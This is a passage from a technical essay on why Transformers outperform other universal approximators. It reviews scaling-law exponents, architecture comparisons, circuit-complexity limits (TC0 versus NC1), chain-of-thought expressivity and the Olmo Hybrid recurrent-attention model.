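The most general positive results on learning are similarly weak. A learning method is universally consistent if, for any distribution of the data, its error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (Ghosh, Bose and Das, 2025) proves this for a variant of the Transformer that works in hyperbolic space, with ordinary Transformers as a limiting case. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that training finds the weights that best fit the examples.

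Their rate is on the order of $t^{-1/2d}$, where $d$ is the size of the token vectors. They use $t$ for both the number of tokens and the number of samples. If $t$ is the number of samples and the vectors have 768 entries, halving this bound takes $2^{1536}$ (about $10^{462}$) times as many samples. Predicting from the nearest neighbours of an input is also universally consistent if the number of neighbours grows at a suitable rate, so consistency doesn't distinguish Transformers from much simpler methods either.

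### Predicting how fast language models improve

Scaling laws are fitted formulas for how a language model's loss falls as the model or its training data grows. The loss often falls roughly as a power of the model or dataset size. If the exponent is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the loss by about 21%. Researchers may therefore be able to use approximation theory to make predictions about scaling that experiments can test.

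Havrilla and Liao derive exponents for Transformers with ReLU attention in place of softmax. For Hölder functions on data of intrinsic dimension $k$, they prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as

$$N^{-2\beta/(2\beta + k)}\ \text{ with } N \text{ examples},\qquad W^{-2\beta/k}\ \text{ with } W \text{ parameters},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For language they assume $\beta = 1$, so the exponents are $2/(2+k)$ for data and $2/k$ for model size.

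They trained models with 125 million parameters on three datasets: web pages (OpenWebText), database code in SQL, and simple artificial stories (TinyStories). To estimate $k$, they took the token vectors from a trained model's last layer and measured how distance increases from each vector's nearest neighbour to its 20th nearest. The observed data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them, though usually too high. TinyStories had the lowest estimated dimension and the fastest improvement, as the theory predicts.

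For larger models, Havrilla and Liao used exponents other researchers had published. They also derived a relation between the two exponents that doesn't require an estimate of $k$. The table applies their formulas to their figures for GPT-2 and DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla.

| Model | Exponent for | Predicted from | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Data | Intrinsic dimension of 15.56 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
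| GPT-2 | Model size | Intrinsic dimension of 15.56 | 0.129 | 0.076 |
| GPT-2 | Data | Model-size exponent | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla | Data | Model-size exponent | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla | Model size | Data exponent | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The predictions for data are fairly close, but the model-size exponent predicted for GPT-2 from its intrinsic dimension is about 70% too high. (Havrilla and Liao write that their theory underestimates the model-size exponents, but their own figures for GPT-2 imply the opposite.)

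The agreement on data is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any intrinsic dimension from about 12 to 18 gives an exponent within 0.02 of 0.12. The estimated dimension also depends on the model that supplies the vectors. On the Pile, a large collection of text, it rose from 15.56 with a model of 410 million parameters to 20.02 with one of 12.8 billion. This increase lowers the predicted data exponent from 0.114 to 0.091, a change about as large as the reported accuracy.

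Observed exponents also depend on the fitting method. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Suppose the unavoidable loss is 1.7, and the remaining loss starts at 1.0 and falls with model size with an exponent of 0.34. When the model becomes 1,000 times larger, the total loss falls from 2.70 to about 1.80. A straight line through these two points on a log-log plot gives an exponent of only 0.06. The Chinchilla fit separates out the unavoidable loss and the GPT-2 fit doesn't, which helps explain why their model-size exponents are so different.

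If the model-size formula were exact, the two exponents would imply intrinsic dimensions of about 26 and 6, although both models learned mainly from English text. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses the same formula, attributes the discrepancy to undertrained large models in the earlier fits. It also cautions that measured exponents mix the effects of approximation, optimization and data coverage, so the implied dimensions are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

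A later theory doesn't use intrinsic dimension. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that no existing theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. Its formula uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the data exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

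Neither approach explains why Transformers do better than other architectures. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula contains only properties of the text. Havrilla and Liao's exponents depend only on the smoothness of the function and the intrinsic dimension of the data, and they cite earlier theorems in which the error of feed-forward and convolutional networks also falls at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension. So even if we could predict a Transformer's exponent perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether another universal architecture, trained on the same data, would improve just as fast.

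## Architectures that share the property but perform differently

Before Transformers, recurrent networks dominated machine translation and convolutional networks dominated image recognition. Both are universal approximators, as are ordinary multilayer networks and many kernel machines, so a lack of universality cannot explain their limitations.

### Other universal families

The one-hidden-layer networks in the 1989 theorems are universal because that layer can be made as wide as needed. Narrow networks are also universal if they can be made as deep as needed. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) cites a theorem that, with enough layers, $n + m + 2$ units per layer are enough to approximate any continuous function from $n$ numbers to $m$ numbers, under very mild conditions on the activation function. For ten inputs and two outputs, that is 14 units per layer.

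A convolutional network slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along its input and uses the same weights at every place. Zhou (2018), in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that such networks are universal if they may be deep enough, even though each filter stays short. The proof treats the weights of a filter as the coefficients of a polynomial. Applying one filter after another multiplies the polynomials, so a chain of short filters acts like one long filter. For example,

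$$1 + z^4 = (1 + \sqrt2\,z + z^2)(1 - \sqrt2\,z + z^2),$$

so two filters with three weights each can replace the filter (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Every real polynomial factors into real pieces of degree one or two, so short filters can reproduce a filter of any length. Zhou makes the long filter contain all the weight vectors of a wide one-hidden-layer network, placed end to end, and the classical kind of approximation then carries over.

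Zhou's networks output a single number, while those in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding* (2022) output a vector for every position, as Transformers do. The zeros added at the edges serve as positional encoding. Without edges, a convolution would treat all positions alike and could not compute a function that depends on position.

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates a vector called the hidden state:

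$$h_t = \sigma(A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t + \theta).$$

*Minimal Width for Universal Property of Deep RNN* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) proves that stacks of recurrent layers can approximate every continuous function in which each output depends only on the tokens so far. GPT-style Transformers have the same restriction. If the inputs and outputs have 768 numbers each, 1,539 units per layer are enough for sequences of any length, although the length must be fixed in advance and the number of layers may have to grow. The result also holds for LSTMs and GRUs, the recurrent designs engineers used most. The theorem limits the error at every input, whereas Yun and colleagues' theorem for Transformers limits only the average error. For average error, *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (2023) shows that recurrent ReLU networks need the same minimum width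 as ordinary ones.

A kernel machine computes a sum $\sum_i c_i\,\kappa(x_i, x)$, so it is universal if its kernel is. *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) proved that a kernel is universal exactly when combinations of its features can approximate every continuous function. The exponentiated product $e^{x\cdot y}$ is universal because combinations of its features include every polynomial. *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) notes that a polynomial kernel is not universal. A classical kernel machine that uses $e^{x\cdot y}$, which is nearly the same kernel as in standard attention, is therefore universal too.

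| Family | What may grow | Continuous functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | Width or depth | All |
| Convolutional network | Depth | All |
| Recurrent network, LSTM or GRU | Depth | Those that use only the tokens so far, at a fixed length |
| Bidirectional recurrent network | Depth | All functions of sequences of a fixed length |
| Kernel machine with a universal kernel | Number of points $x_i$ | All |
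| Transformer with positional encoding | Depth | All functions of sequences of a fixed length |

Song and colleagues call it "reasonable to speculate" that the success of deep learning is partly due to universality. That may be right about deep learning in general, but the same reasoning would apply to both recurrent networks and the Transformers that replaced them.

### Are Transformers cheaper?

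Transformers may still need fewer parameters than these other architectures to approximate the functions behind language. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* argues that it is useful to compare how efficiently architectures approximate the kinds of functions that occur in practice.

To establish such an advantage for Transformers, someone would have to find a function that matters for language, show that a Transformer of practical size approximates it, and prove that no recurrent or convolutional network of similar size can. The last step requires a lower bound for the rival architecture, but most published theorems give upper bounds, and those don't clearly favour Transformers. Zhou shows that a convolutional network can approximate very smooth functions of $d$ inputs within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ parameters, which avoids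 the curse of dimensionality. But the functions must have more than $2 + d/2$ derivatives, so a function of 100 inputs needs at least 53.

Measurements of trained models are more favourable to the reply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that loss falls with computation at different exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. It attributes most of the measured progress in training efficiency to the move from LSTMs to Transformers and to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. Even a small difference in exponents can matter at large budgets. If the avoidable loss falls with an exponent of 0.06 for Transformers and 0.05 for LSTMs, and the two are level at some small budget, then at 1,000 times that budget an LSTM would need about 4 times as much computation to match the Transformer. At a million times that budget, it would need about 16 times as much.

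But a trained model's loss contains all three kinds of error, so a better exponent could come from easier training or better generalization instead of a better approximation rate. The same problem affects the broadest comparison of architectures, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained ten architectures, with roughly 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text for the same number of steps, then trained the models further on language-understanding tasks, including a collection called GLUE. The table shows four of the architectures at almost exactly the same size, about 740 million parameters. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with small multilayer networks that mix tokens according to their positions, though Tay and colleagues used it only in the half of the model that reads the input. Their Performer used a simpler ReLU kernel.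 The slope is the fitted fall in log perplexity, a measure of loss, for each tenfold increase in computation.

| Architecture | Log perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE score | Training steps per second | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.61 | 86.4 | 3.6 | 0.54 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1.73 | 52.2 | 3.9 | 0.32 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.76 | 76.8 | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.16 | 62.4 | 4.4 | 0.25 |

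The standard Transformer had one of the lowest losses at this size and the steepest slope of all ten architectures. However, the slopes depend on which results are included. A line fitted to only the paper's main results still has a slope of 0.54 for the Transformer, but 0.49 for Performer and 0.46 for MLP-Mixer.

An MLP-Mixer with 2.86 billion parameters predicted web text as well as the 738-million-parameter Transformer, with a log perplexity of 1.61. But after both models were trained further, the Mixer scored only 57.3 on GLUE, 29 points below the Transformer. Many GLUE tasks require comparing two sentences, and Tay and colleagues suggest that architectures without attention in the input half are poorly equipped for that. This could be a limit on what the Mixer can represent at its size, or on what it learns from the smaller set of task examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations,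 because changing the architecture changed both.

### A convolutional network inside a larger one

An experiment can test whether expressive power explains a performance gap if the weaker architecture can certainly represent the stronger one's solution. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) used the fact that a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with many weights set to zero and the rest tied together. For an image of 4 × 4 pixels, a filter of 3 × 3 weights fits in four places, so the equivalent fully connected layer has 4 × 16 = 64 weights, of which 36 are copies of the nine filter weights and 28 are zero. A fully connected layer can therefore compute everything that the convolutional one can, and much else.

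They first trained a small convolutional network for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified about 72% of the test images correctly. At various points in this training, they copied the network into its fully connected equivalent, removed the constraints, and continued training for 100 epochs. They also trained the same fully connected architecture from an ordinary random start.

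| Starting point of the fully connected network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 55–57.5% (the paper gives both figures) |
| Copy of an untrained convolutional network | About 62.5% |
| Copy of a convolutional network after about 20 epochs | Above 72% |
| Copy of a fully trained convolutional network | About 72% |

These fully connected networks all have the same architecture, so expressivity can't explain why their results differ. Failure to fit the training data can't explain it either, because training brought the loss close to zero with or without the constraints. Many solutions fit the data, and the networks reached different ones.

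Starting from a convolutional network also had a lasting effect. In the copied networks, the weights that a convolutional network would set to zero never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. These extra weights were useless on their own, but in the networks copied early they improved accuracy when combined with the filters, apparently by matching whole silhouettes.

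D'Ascoli and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the copied networks than for the original, and they acknowledge that a fair choice is hard to define. They found the same pattern with another training algorithm and with AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) built on this approach by adding an intermediate family, locally connected networks, which use a different filter at each position. Each family can compute everything that any more constrained one can. Yet in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment, the most expressive family did worst when it started from ordinary random weights.

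### Guiding a recurrent network with a Transformer

There is no such simple way to copy a recurrent network into a Transformer, or the reverse. *Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how a network is trained. While the network learns a task, an extra term in its loss encourages its layers to resemble those of another network, the guide, whose weights stay fixed. The finished model does not include the guide, so its architecture and size are unchanged.

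To compare layers of different widths, the method computes similarities between examples. For a batch of 256 inputs, each layer produces a table of 256 × 256 inner products. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables of the two layers after centring, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KK)\,\operatorname{tr}(LL)}},$$

which is 1 when the tables are proportional. Training minimizes the task loss plus $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$ for each pair of layers.

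A guide with random weights, unlike a trained one, has learned nothing from the data that it could pass on, so any benefit must come from its architecture. The table shows the results for both kinds of guide. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as the number of equally likely options, so lower is better. The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses.

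| Network and task | Alone | Untrained guide | Trained guide | Guide's own result after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, language (perplexity) | 69.2 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 34.2 |
| Recurrent, copying numbers | 14.4% | 42.6% | 23.3% | 97.0% |
| Transformer, parity | 72.0% | 70.4% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Wide fully connected, ImageNet | 34.1% | 39.5% | 43.0% | 89.2% |
| Deep convolutional without residual connections, ImageNet | 70.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% | 93.0% |

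Guiding the recurrent network with a trained Transformer that had the same number of layers lowered its perplexity from 69 to 40. A recurrent network of that size therefore has weights that achieve 40, but ordinary training had not found them. This means at least 29 of the 35 points that originally separated it from the Transformer were not due to limited expressivity. The remaining six could be due to either expressivity or training.

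There is weaker evidence that the Transformer's architecture alone supplies a useful bias. The untrained guide closed only about 27% of the gap in perplexity. It helped far more on copying, where it beat the trained guide, but made no clear difference on parity or for the deep convolutional network. The experiments were also small. The recurrent network was a plain five-layer one, not an LSTM, and Subramaniam and colleagues did not train their networks to convergence. They report a context length of 50 tokens for the language experiments but a window of 256 for the Transformer guide, which may have widened the original gap.

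### Learning from examples without attention

Transformers can learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights, and many researchers have attributed this ability to attention. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) tested whether plain multilayer networks can do the same, comparing models trained with equal amounts of computation.

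In the regression task, each prompt contains $L$ examples with eight inputs $x_i$ and one output $y_i = \beta\cdot x_i$ plus noise. The hidden vector $\beta$ is different in every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples and then predict the output for a new input. The best possible prediction uses ridge regression, which estimates

$$\hat\beta = \Bigl(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\mathsf T} + \lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i x_i\,y_i ,$$

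where $\lambda$ depends on the noise. This is a continuous function of the examples, so the classical theorem guarantees that some multilayer network approximates it on any bounded domain, for every $L$.

With enough computation, Transformers, MLP-Mixers and plain multilayer networks all came close to the lowest possible error on short prompts. Transformers did slightly better when computation was limited. But with more than 26 examples in the prompt, the plain networks did little better than always predicting zero. The Mixers stayed near the optimum even for very long prompts, while the Transformers became somewhat less stable.

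A likely reason for the failure is that a plain multilayer network has separate weights for every position, so it has to learn separately how to use the third example and the thirtieth. Transformers and Mixers use the same weights to process each position's vector. All three families are universal approximators if their size is not limited (a Mixer can reduce to a plain multilayer network when one token contains the entire input), so universal approximation does not explain why the plain network failed and the other two succeeded.

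On another task, classifying a new point from labelled points in the prompt, plain networks matched Transformers, even with longer prompts. They did better than Transformers on tasks from psychology, such as finding the odd one out among several points, while using less computation. All these tasks are synthetic, and Tong and Pehlevan leave open how multilayer networks would compare on real tasks at scale. In Tay and colleagues' experiments with text, the Mixers clearly did worse than Transformers. Learning from examples in the prompt doesn't seem to depend on attention, whatever advantage attention has on text.

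### Inductive bias, optimization and hardware

If competing architectures are also universal approximators, something else must explain why they perform differently. The best evidence for inductive bias comes from the embedded convolutional network, where several versions of one architecture fitted the training data but only some did well on new images. Since they all fitted the training data, limited expressivity cannot explain that gap. Expressivity still matters because an inductive bias can only select among functions the architecture can represent.

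That experiment was about convolutions, and convolutional networks have a stronger built-in bias for images than Transformers do. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared how closely different image models resemble activity in the visual system of primates. Convolutional networks resembled it closely even before training. Models with weaker biases, including vision Transformers, needed more data to catch up, and the differences shrank as the data grew. The study's comparison measured resemblance to a brain rather than accuracy, but the pattern suggests that Transformers do well with plentiful data partly because a strong built-in bias matters less then. For language, the helpful bias might instead be the ability to match tokens by content, or a preference for functions of low sensitivity, which change little when one part of the input changes.

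Some of the bias may be common to many architectures. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports scaling laws of the same form across several architectures and datasets and attributes them to a bias that arises during training. The exponents still depend on the setup. Because the architectures share the form of the law, it can't explain why Transformers do better, though differences in the exponents might.

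The guided recurrent network is the best evidence for ease of optimization as an explanation. The usual explanation for such training failures is the vanishing gradient. In a recurrent layer, the influence of an early token passes through the matrix $A$ once for every later token. If each step shrinks that influence to 90% of its previous value, only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps, and training gets almost no signal about how to use the early token. Attention, by contrast, connects any two tokens within a single layer. Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they obtained better fits by changing only the training objective. When a change in training alone closes most of a gap, as it did for the recurrent network, the main explanation is optimization rather than expressivity, although the network must still be able to represent a good solution.

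The hardware explanation is that the same recurrence limits parallel computation during training. A recurrent layer must compute the first 999 hidden states in order before it can compute $h_{1000}$. A Transformer can process all 1,000 tokens at once, which suits chips built to do many multiplications in parallel. With the same chips and training time, an engineer can therefore make a Transformer larger than a recurrent network or train it on more text.

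This must have helped Transformers displace recurrent networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. The LSTM comparison measured loss against the amount of computation, not time, so faster hardware use would not produce the difference in exponents. Speed also doesn't explain the Transformer's lead over other architectures that process tokens in parallel. In Tay and colleagues' experiments on identical chips, the 740-million-parameter Performer and MLP-Mixer both trained faster than the Transformer of the same size but had higher losses.

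Of the three explanations, hardware fit is the most compatible with an explanation based on expressivity. A faster architecture can be larger with the same computing resources, and a larger model can have a smaller approximation error. Some newer recurrent designs, such as linear recurrent models, can also process a whole passage in parallel during training, which makes it easier to test how much parallel training contributes by itself.

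## Expressive power over inputs of any length, and whether more of it makes better language models

Transformers and recurrent networks are both universal approximators on inputs of a fixed length, but they can differ in which tasks a single model, with a fixed number of layers and weights, can solve for inputs of every length. Transformers are probably weaker than some recurrent networks by that measure. Several laboratories now build language models that combine the two, and researchers can use these hybrids to test whether greater expressive power improves a language model.

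### One model for every length

Yun and colleagues' theorem allows a different Transformer, as large as necessary, for each input length, target function and permitted error. If the weights may depend on the input length without restriction, Transformers can even solve problems that no computer program can solve, as Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of techniques for writing algorithms directly into a Transformer's weights.

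For example, no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. But there are only finitely many programs of up to 1,000 characters, so a table of the right answers exists, and a large enough Transformer could contain it. Nobody knows how to compute that table, and programs of 1,001 characters would need another table.

Expressivity over all lengths rules this out by fixing the model first. The input can then get longer, but the model can't get larger. Theorists study this kind of expressivity by comparing Transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here, and in both the number of gates may grow only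 as fast as some power of the input length:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve at every length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and a gate can have any number of inputs.
- **NC1** contains the problems that circuits can solve if each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length. Each doubling of the input allows a few more levels of gates.

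Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it.

A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual proof, which replaces each operation inside a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then connects these circuits. The total depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages many numbers. The result assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, to about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 bits for a million. If the precision is fixed, Transformers can't even solve every problem in TC0.

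Transformers are therefore both universal approximators and limited to TC0. For any fixed input length, some Transformer approximates the target function, but for some functions no single Transformer works at every length.

### Five shuffled objects

Tracking five objects as someone shuffles them is the standard example of a task that is probably outside TC0. If the objects start in the order A B C D E, swapping the first two and then the second and third gives B C A D E, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. Computing the result of such a sequence of updates is called state tracking, and it is also needed to follow a program's variables as they are reassigned or a chess game from its list of moves.

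David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a sequence of shuffles of five objects. If one Transformer could track five objects through any number of swaps, it could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be equal. So if NC1 is larger than TC0, as theorists believe, no such Transformer exists. The proof doesn't work for four objects, and tracking four is a TC0 problem.

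This limit is much less severe for sequences of practical length. A Transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting shuffles in pairs, and so on, using one layer per round, so it needs 7 layers for 128 swaps and 12 for 4,096. Each layer can be small, because about 125 ReLU units are enough to combine two shuffles if each shuffle is represented by a 5-by-5 table of zeros and ones. A Transformer with 32 layers therefore has enough depth for far more swaps than a passage of text is likely to contain, although training might not find this solution.

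### Recall, and the architectures that combine both abilities

Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness. Suppose a program defines a list of $m$ bits and later looks up the bit at position 36. A Transformer can retrieve it with one attention head if the query encodes the number 36 and each key encodes its own position, because the matching key gets the highest score. A recurrent network processes the list before the lookup, so it must store every bit in its hidden state in case that bit is needed. There are $2^m$ possible lists, so the state needs at least $m$ bits, and a state of fixed size is too small once the list is long enough. This limit doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

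Many recent recurrent networks are linear, which means that they apply no activation function between one state and the next. Each update is then a matrix multiplication, and because matrix products can be grouped in any way, chips can process many tokens in parallel during training. One widely used design, Gated DeltaNet, stores values under keys in a matrix $S$. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version with the update

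$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\bigl(I - 2\beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\mathsf T}\bigr) + v_t k_t^{\mathsf T},\qquad y_t = S_t\,q_t .$$

The key $k_t$ has length 1, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are between 0 and 1. If $2\beta_t = 1$, the bracket erases whatever the matrix held under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ in its place. The number $\alpha_t$ makes older contents fade.

The original design has $\beta_t$ where this version has $2\beta_t$, and the extra 2 matters a lot for state tracking. Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, and suppose the state holds the numbers 3 and 7. With a coefficient of 1, the bracket replaces both numbers with their average, 5, which loses the information about which was larger. With a coefficient of 2, it swaps them, giving 7 and 3. The swap has a negative eigenvalue because it reverses the sign of the difference between the two numbers. The original design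 can shrink or erase this difference but can't reverse it.

With negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet can track five objects through any number of swaps. Mamba, another linear recurrent network, is limited to TC0, as Transformers are. Merrill and colleagues also define a task that combines state tracking with recall. In this task, a program stores five positions in variables, shuffles the variables, and then looks up the bit at one of the stored positions. The table shows what a single model can do at every input length.

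| Architecture | Five shuffled objects | List lookup | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Mamba | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | No | No |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid of that Gated DeltaNet and attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hybrid can solve the combined task by shuffling the positions in its recurrent layers and then retrieving the bit with attention, or by retrieving all five bits first and then shuffling them. Merrill and colleagues prove a more general result for inputs followed by enough blank tokens, which give a model more room to compute. With these tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, while hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating a nested logical formula.

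They also trained small four-layer models on the three tasks, written as short programs. For state tracking and the combined task, the training sequences had up to 64 updates. The table gives each model's fraction of correct answers in its best training run.

| Model | State tracking, 128 updates | Lookup in 128 bits | Combined task, 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
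| Transformer | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results match the theory, but the theory can't explain all of them. Even with four updates, the Transformer was right only 51% of the time. Four updates need only two rounds of pairing, so a Transformer with four layers can very likely represent the solution. The recurrent network's state held at least 16,000 numbers per layer, more than enough to store 128 bits. Both models seem to have failed to learn a solution they could have represented.

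### What intermediate tokens add

The TC0 limit applies to a Transformer that answers immediately. A language model can generate intermediate tokens, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model adds each new token to its input and runs all its layers again. To track five objects as they are swapped, it can write down the new order after every swap, so it only has to compute one swap at a time.

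How much this helps depends on the number of intermediate tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, Transformers stay within TC0. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, Transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This result uses an idealized form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. With no limit on the number of tokens, Transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can, given enough time and memory.

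Most proofs of Turing completeness also relied on idealized attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues gave the first proof for softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (2025). Their Transformer imitates a counter machine, a simple computer whose only memory is a few counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Each intermediate token records one step, and attention recovers a counter's value by comparing how many tokens raised it with how many lowered it. When the order of the input matters, the construction also needs relative positional encodings. It also multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the length, which the standard formula doesn't do. They prove that an idealized training procedure, which prefers simpler Transformers, would learn to solve such tasks at every length from examples of limited length.

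Like universal approximation, Turing completeness doesn't explain why Transformers work well, because an architecture can have it and still perform badly. For example, a machine with only two counters is Turing-complete but would be useless as a language model.

The TC0 limit may still matter during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. If a program swaps some variables and then prints one of them, the model has to predict the printed value without writing any intermediate steps. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared architectures mainly by how well they learn from pretraining.

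### A 7-billion-parameter hybrid

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, start from what they call the expressivity thesis, that an architecture should be "as expressive as possible" while remaining trainable and fast enough for pretraining at scale. Classical statistics gives a reason to limit expressivity, because a more flexible family of functions can have a larger estimation error. Merrill and colleagues respond that neural networks seem to have a bias towards simple functions that prevents this, so designers can let training find the right function. The fully connected networks from the previous section are a counterexample, because they were more expressive than convolutional networks but did worse on new images.

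To test the thesis, Merrill and colleagues modified Olmo 3 7B, a Transformer from the same institute. Three quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to nearby earlier tokens. They replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues and kept full attention in every fourth layer. The new model, Olmo Hybrid, has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3. They trained it on about 6 trillion tokens, at a speed similar to Olmo 3's.

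Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The next table shows benchmark scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Benchmark group | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
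|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After mid-training, the hybrid was ahead in every group. It also did better on very long inputs, scoring 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. The hybrid scored 85.0 with a method that removes the positional encodings.

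State tracking doesn't explain the pattern across subjects very well. Merrill and colleagues mainly use short programs as examples of tasks that Transformers can't express, yet the hybrid was worse at code after pretraining and only 0.8 points better after mid-training. Its largest gains were on multiple-choice questions, which mostly test knowledge.

Later training to follow instructions and reason produced mixed results. The hybrid kept its lead on knowledge, but after training on long chains of thought, it scored 66.2 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 69.6 for Olmo 3. After the last stage, which trained the models to answer without a long chain of thought, the scores were 10.1 and 23.5. Intermediate tokens could cancel the hybrid's advantage in expressivity, but that wouldn't explain why it scored lower. Merrill and colleagues suspect that training data chosen for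 Olmo 3 suited the hybrid less well, and found that the hybrid's scores were sensitive to software settings.

The comparison at 7 billion parameters also has several confounds. Olmo Hybrid used an improved data mixture from a larger Olmo 3 model and a different learning rate schedule, though early runs with the original mixture showed similar trends. The hybrid also trained more stably. Sudden jumps in the size of its training updates stayed rare, while in Olmo 3 they became more common over time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier optimization.

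### The scaling study

A set of smaller experiments removed most of these confounds. Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and settings, and measured each at five points in training. To the 35 results for each architecture they fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

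where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

When all five constants could vary, the fits were too uncertain to show which constants differed between the architectures. Merrill and colleagues therefore set both exponents to 0.22 and fitted only $E$, $A$ and $B$. The data coefficient $B$ was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. With an exponent of 0.22, the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens than the Transformer to reduce the data term to the same value.

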